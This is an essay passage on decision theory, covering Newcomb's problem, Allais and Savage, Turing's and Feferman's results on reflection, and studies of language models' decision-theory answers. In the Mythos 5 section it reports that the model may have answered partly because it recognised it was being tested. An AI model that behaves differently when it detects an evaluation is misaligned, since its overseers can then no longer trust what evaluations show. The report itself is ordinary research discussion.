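Decision theorists could use a proof assistant to check their representation theorems, which are long and easy to misremember, and to see exactly what each one assumes. *Lean Pool* (2026), a paper on an AI-maintained archive of formal proofs, cites a recent example from a neighbouring field. In work whose subtitle includes the phrase "Assumption Accounting", Ruize Chen and colleagues formalised Robert Aumann's theorem, which says roughly that people who start with the same probabilities cannot knowingly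 disagree.

A formal version would also help when people disagree about what a problem is, as Ahmed and Wells do about the game with the light. To write the game in Lean, Wells would have to specify what the player knows at each point and what she can choose. Somebody could then prove or refute the claim that followers of EDT end up poorer. Ahmed and Wells could still disagree about whether the players had equal opportunities, because Lean would accept any consistent definition of "equal opportunity" either of them wrote.

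Newcomb's problem would be easy to formalise. One file could contain both formulas for expected value, a theorem that taking one box is worth more under EDT's formula, and a theorem that taking both is worth more under CDT's. Lean would accept both theorems, since they are about different quantities. Neither theorem implies anything about what the agent ought to do. To derive that, a causal theorist would have to add an axiom that one ought to choose the act with the highest causal expected value, and an evidential theorist would have to add the corresponding axiom for evidential expected value. Both axioms, together with the assumption that an agent ought to choose only one of the two acts, would produce a contradiction. As with Kunen's proof, people would still have to decide which axiom to give up.

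Functional decision theory would run into trouble earlier, because nobody has a satisfactory account of what would follow if a decision procedure had a different output. Someone could enter her own definition and prove theorems about it, but critics could accept every theorem and still deny that the definition captures what the theory's proponents meant.

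## Whether reflection and greater ability lead to the same principles

Lean can check what follows from a set of axioms, but somebody has to choose the axioms. People might find the right ones by reflecting on what they already believe, or hope that a more capable reasoner will find them. Logicians know precisely what one kind of reflection achieves in arithmetic. The evidence about choices is less precise, and comes from experiments on people and, more recently, on language models.

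### What a mathematician gains by trusting her axioms

Gödel showed that a consistent theory containing ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. But someone who believes the theory presumably also believes that it is consistent, so she can add its consistency as a new axiom. The new theory cannot prove its own consistency either, so she can repeat the step. In 1939 Alan Turing studied how much she could prove by continuing in this way.

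Each addition lets her prove more arithmetic. One can code every proof as a whole number, so a theory is consistent exactly when no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. The previous theory could not prove this statement about whole numbers.

After infinitely many additions, she can pool all the axioms so far into one theory, U, and then add the axiom that U is consistent, which gives a new theory, U+. To state the new axiom, she has to describe U, and since U has infinitely many axioms, she describes it by a program that lists them. Many different programs produce the same list, and Turing found that the choice of program matters a great deal.

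Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody has proved. Suppose her program lists the usual axioms but also tests one more even number at each step. If it ever finds an exception to the conjecture, it adds all the axioms of U+ to the list for U. (A standard construction allows a program to refer to its own output in this way.) She can now argue in U+ as follows:

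1. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture has an exception.
2. The program will find it, so U will include the axiom that U is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so U is inconsistent.
4. But U+ has an axiom that U is consistent, so the conjecture has no exceptions.

If the conjecture is true, the program never finds an exception, U contains only the usual axioms, and the proof is sound. The same trick works for any true claim that can be checked number by number. But if the conjecture is false, the program produces an inconsistent theory, which "proves" the conjecture anyway. The mathematician cannot tell whether her program is safe without knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, which is what she wanted to find out.

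Solomon Feferman extended the result in 1962 with a stronger addition. Roughly, if a theory proves a claim for each number separately, one may add that the claim holds for all numbers. He showed that for every truth of arithmetic, some series of these additions leads to a theory that proves it. But Feferman and Clifford Spector also found series that go on as long as any program can describe and still miss truths of the simple kind that Turing considered. Reflecting for longer therefore does not guarantee reaching these truths, and nothing in the process identifies a series that would reach them.

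She could insist on proving that a path is safe before taking it. A computer could then list everything she would ever prove, and by Gödel's theorem any such list omits some truths of arithmetic or includes some falsehoods.

This kind of reflection still produces a limited form of agreement. Two mathematicians who start from true axioms and follow different safe paths will never contradict each other about whole numbers, though one may answer questions that the other can't.

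Even a mathematician who knew every truth about the whole numbers could not prove or disprove the continuum hypothesis by adding those truths to ZFC, provided that ZFC proves nothing false about whole numbers. Those truths all hold in Gödel's restricted universe of sets, which has the same whole numbers as the full one, and where the continuum hypothesis is true. Cohen's method of forcing adds new sets but no new whole numbers, so the same truths also hold in a universe where the hypothesis is false. She would need a further axiom about sets, and even large cardinal axioms leave this question open.

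An agent that reflects on its decision rule and can rewrite itself is in the same position as a developer deciding what to build. In Newcomb's problem, followers of CDT and EDT would both rewrite themselves to take one box if the forecast is made after the rewrite, but they would disagree about forecasts made before it. Each would have used its own rule to evaluate that rule, and neither would have made a mistake.

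### Whether people revise choices that break a rule

Savage's representation theorem relies on the sure-thing principle, but he once broke the principle. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he describes his response to the Allais problem, with the usual odds and prizes of $500,000 and $2,500,000. Like most people, he preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of the larger prize in the second.

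He then imagined both choices as draws from 100 numbered tickets and set aside the 89 for which his decision made no difference. For the other 11, both choices came down to whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He decided he would not, so he changed his second choice and concluded that he had corrected an error, though his original answer still attracted him.

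Savage's two choices together violated the principle, but the principle did not determine which one he should change. He could have satisfied it just as well by taking the gamble in the first choice. He decided by asking himself how he felt about the 11 tickets, and someone bolder might have taken the gamble instead. Savage was not a typical subject either, because he had built a theory on the principle.

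In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested people with less at stake. They gave students the Allais problem and then showed them a written argument against their choices. Students who had broken the principle read an argument like Savage's, and those who had followed it read one like Allais's. The students could then change their choices, but most of those who had broken the principle continued to break it.

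Slovic and Tversky ended with an imaginary conversation between Allais and Savage about what this meant. Allais can say that the students understood the principle and rejected it. Savage can reply that they didn't really understand it, because people who understand it accept it. Deciding between them would require a test of understanding other than acceptance. If acceptance is the only evidence of understanding, no experiment could count against Savage.

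Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reached a more encouraging result for Savage in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They asked people which of several general rules, including the independence condition on preferences, they wanted their choices to follow, and gave them a financial reason to answer honestly. The same people then chose between lotteries. When somebody's choices broke a rule she had endorsed, the experimenters pointed this out and let her change her choices, withdraw her support for the rule, or leave both as they were. Many people wanted to follow the standard rules and often revised their choices to fit them.

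Slovic and Tversky's students had to decide whether to accept a principle that someone else was recommending, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects had already endorsed the rule, so changing a choice to follow it meant keeping to their own standard. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects had also met the rule in general terms, before they faced lotteries that might have made them doubt it. Someone who begins with the Allais problem may instead judge the rule by whether it fits her choices.

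The choice of rules also matters. Nielsen and Rehbeck included some that few people would want to break on purpose, such as the rule against choosing a lottery when another gives a better chance of every improvement. A person who breaks that rule has probably misread the numbers. The Allais problem is the hardest case for the independence condition, and its sums are so large that many people think certainty is worth protecting.

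Nielsen and Rehbeck's result is still good evidence that some violations are mistakes by people's own standards, since their subjects were free to drop the rule instead of changing their choices. But it does not show that someone who rejects the independence condition from the start, as Buchak does, would accept it after thinking longer. Neither experiment covered Newcomb's problem, where both answers are compatible with the condition.

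### Language models that understand both theories

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times and vary how long it reasons. Redwood Research's DTBench separately measures a model's ability to work out what each theory recommends and its attitude to the theories, so a model that favours EDT can still get full marks for ability by correctly reporting what CDT recommends.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the ability questions right. Random guessing gets 40%, according to Epoch AI. If disagreement about Newcomb's problem came only from misunderstanding the theories, we would expect models this good to agree on an answer.

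When Oesterheld and colleagues introduced the questions in 2024, they found that models with greater ability tended to agree more with EDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports the same pattern among recent Claude models. It also reports that both ability and agreement with EDT rise when a model uses more computation to answer.

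Giving a model extra computation is the closest thing here to an experiment on reflection, because the model and its training stay the same. Wei Dai feared that thinking hard about morality might be a random walk. If these models' reasoning were a random walk, more of it would not keep moving them towards the same theory.

But the theory in question may not be EDT. The attitude questions measure agreement with EDT or CDT, and functional decision theory usually gives the same answers as EDT on them. Anthropic looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 had worked out what functional decision theory or a similar theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that the recommendation matched EDT's, and it always chose that option. In the other 12, it concluded that functional decision theory agreed with CDT instead, and it followed functional decision theory in 10. These are the model's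 own judgements of what functional decision theory implies, because no expert had labelled the questions for that theory.

In one of the 12 cases, an agent may have a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying can't affect whether there is a scandal.

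Functional decision theory also recommends refusing, because it compares policies. If the chance of a scandal is 1%, the average losses are:

- pay when the letter comes: 0.99 × $100 million + 0.01 × $150 million = $100.5 million
- refuse when the letter comes: 0.01 × $150 million = $1.5 million

Those who would pay get the letter whenever there is no scandal, while those who would refuse get it only when there is a scandal, in which case they would have lost the $150 million anyway.

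Mythos 5 went through this reasoning and refused to pay. It also recognised the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they argue for refusing, and noted what the "expected answer" was. Anthropic says the model may have refused partly because it knew it was being tested. This makes the effect of extra computation harder to interpret, because a model that reasons for longer has more time both to work out a problem and to remember what has been written about it.

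### Answering questions and playing the game

Models that describe a theory correctly may not act on it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues had nine models choose whether to cooperate or defect in a game like the twins' problem. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times.

With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% at a score of 80%, then fell to zero as the score rose further. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

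The models' written reasoning partly explains this. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate agent whose choice it could not affect, as a causal theorist would. Other models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice and used it to calculate expected value, much as EDT recommends. So models from different companies gave the kinds of argument that human theorists give and reached different conclusions.

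Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models where the score had supposedly come from. One set of scores was based on answers to Newcomb-like questions, and others on moral dilemmas, personality tests or coin tosses. Under EDT, a similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about what the other player will do. Matching coin tosses provide no such evidence, yet Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to those scores too. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified them as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

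This makes it doubtful that the models were applying EDT carefully. Some seem to have learned to treat "you are similar" as a cue to cooperate. The experiment used several smaller or cheaper models, so more capable ones might do better. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to infer from a model's questionnaire answers that it has settled on a principle.

### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

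Language models agree with each other more than philosophers do. David Freeborn of Northeastern University gave a range of them the 2020 PhilPapers survey, and the university reports that they often gave the same answers to questions that divide philosophers. An informal test, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, found the models unanimous on three such questions. They take one box in Newcomb's problem, are thirders about Sleeping Beauty, and would smoke in the case where a single condition causes both smoking and cancer. The test's author admits that a rigorous version would put the questions to each model thousands of times.

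Functional decision theory recommends taking one box and smoking, so these answers fit Anthropic's suggestion about Mythos 5. They also fit evidential decision theory if the smoker already knows enough about her own desires that she learns nothing new about her health from smoking.

It is tempting to conclude that the models have all found the right answer. How much their agreement is worth depends on how they came to it. Suppose a question has two possible answers that seem equally likely beforehand, and each of ten models has a 60% chance of being right. If the models make their mistakes independently and all ten agree, the odds in favour of their answer are:

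(0.6 / 0.4)^10 = about 58 to 1

If all ten models took the answer from the same text, the odds are 1.5 to 1, the same as from asking one model.

Real models are somewhere between these extremes, but there are reasons to think they are far from independent. Companies train them on much of the same text, and Kundu and colleagues cite research that found similar errors in models from different companies. According to the write-up of the informal test, people who write about decision theory online, such as members of the forum LessWrong, may favour one-boxing and thirding more than others do. Another suggestion is that one-boxing is easier to justify in words because it makes more money.

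The models are not copying academic philosophers, who lean the other way. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, two boxes led among specialists in many fields besides decision theory. Among 100 philosophers of language, 47% favoured two boxes and 25% one. Among 53 general philosophers of science, the figures were 51% and 26%.

Expertise is therefore associated with opposite answers in the two groups. Nearly three quarters of the specialists take both boxes, while the models that understand decision theory best tend to favour theories that recommend taking one. If Newcomb's problem has a correct answer, greater understanding cannot be leading both groups to it. Teaching and self-selection might explain the specialists' view, and training text might explain the models'. Someone who dismisses one group's view for such reasons should be equally suspicious of the other's.

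A better test would use models that had never read about Newcomb's problem. Developers could remove discussions of decision theory from the training text, describe the problem to the trained model and see what it concluded. If several models trained on very different texts still agreed, that would be evidence similar to the evidence for projective determinacy, which set theorists derived from incompatible assumptions. Developers would also have to check the rest of the models' training, since a system can learn from rewards to take one box or two, depending on what the predictor responds to.

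### Looking for convergence

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a plan for making AI systems better at philosophy that uses agreement between systems as a test. Human philosophers would grade the first systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the graders liked the conclusions. The best of those systems would grade the next ones, and so on. The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write, as many readers of great philosophers do. Developers could run several such series and trust the answers that the resulting systems agreed on.

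He gives perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build an AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. He also allows that the plan might fail because philosophers can reason equally well and reach different conclusions. An ideal follower of Kant, for instance, may be no better or worse than an ideal utilitarian. The same could be true of ideal causal and evidential decision theorists.

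People can grade arguments, but the grades depend on who gives them. Cooper and colleagues collected 1,461 arguments against various positions, including some in decision theory, and one researcher rated nearly all of them. Several people independently rated a sample of about 50, then discussed them for seven to eight hours. Because human ratings are noisy, the team estimates that even the best possible model would score only about 85 out of 100. The human raters agreed with each other more than the models agreed with them, so the grades are not arbitrary. But if the original raters share a blind spot, each later system may learn it from the one before.

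One would have to compare the systems' conclusions directly to learn whether they have converged, because their own reports of similarity can't be relied on. Kundu and colleagues showed models each other's answers and reasoning on a set of very hard exam questions and asked how similar the other model was. The models reported high similarity, although their answers seldom matched.

### Choosing methods by their record

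Carl Shulman's plan, as Bentham's Bulldog describes it, is meant to work without graders. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to form beliefs in different ways. The systems might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions or simplicity, or in whether they trust judgements about particular cases or general principles. The developers would test them all on questions that people can check, in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting. They would then put philosophical questions to whichever system did best, or to a mixture of the best few in case one had a peculiar flaw.

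The plan is appealing because people already trust a careful scientist's judgement on new questions based on her record on old ones. It would also expose bad methods, such as believing whatever one wants to be true.

But the test can only separate methods that give different answers to checkable questions. Suppose two systems both accept ZFC, but one also accepts the continuum hypothesis and the other rejects it. Neither addition lets a system prove anything new about whole numbers, so neither gives its system an advantage, however many calculations the developers check. The developers could still prefer one system because its general habits of thought had worked better elsewhere, but they would have to assume that those habits are also reliable about infinite sets.

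Decision theory presents the same difficulty. Followers of CDT and EDT can make identical forecasts, including forecasts of how much one-boxers and two-boxers will win, and still disagree about how to act on them. Adding a contest in which the systems play against predictors and keep their winnings would only bring back the dispute over whether average winnings are the right measure of a good choice.

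Bentham's Bulldog grants that good reasoning in checkable subjects may mostly consist of finding simple theories that fit the data, while some questions in philosophy may depend on having the right intuitions to begin with. More generally, if a system starts from mistaken assumptions, reflection may make its beliefs consistent without correcting them.

Turing's and Feferman's results show how this can happen even in mathematics, since a person can go on trusting her axioms and adding to them forever without getting closer to settling the continuum hypothesis. In decision theory, researchers can already measure consistency on its own. Cooper and colleagues check, for example, whether a model ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. A perfectly consistent model would pass every such check, whether it took one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

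Bentham's Bulldog replies that people know things they could not have learned from consistency alone. It is consistent to believe that the universe began five minutes ago, complete with false memories and old-looking rocks, yet people know that it didn't. Evolution gave people a general ability to reason and some intuitions, and these turned out to work on questions that had nothing to do with survival, including this one. He thinks training might do the same for an AI system, perhaps with fewer of the biases that distort human intuitions.

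This is a good reason to think that reasoners can have sound starting points that nobody has checked. It helps less in identifying which starting points are sound when capable people disagree. Hardly anyone believes in the five-minute universe, so nobody needs a way to choose between believers and doubters. But Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know that thirders are right about Sleeping Beauty, and a halfer could claim the opposite with equal confidence.
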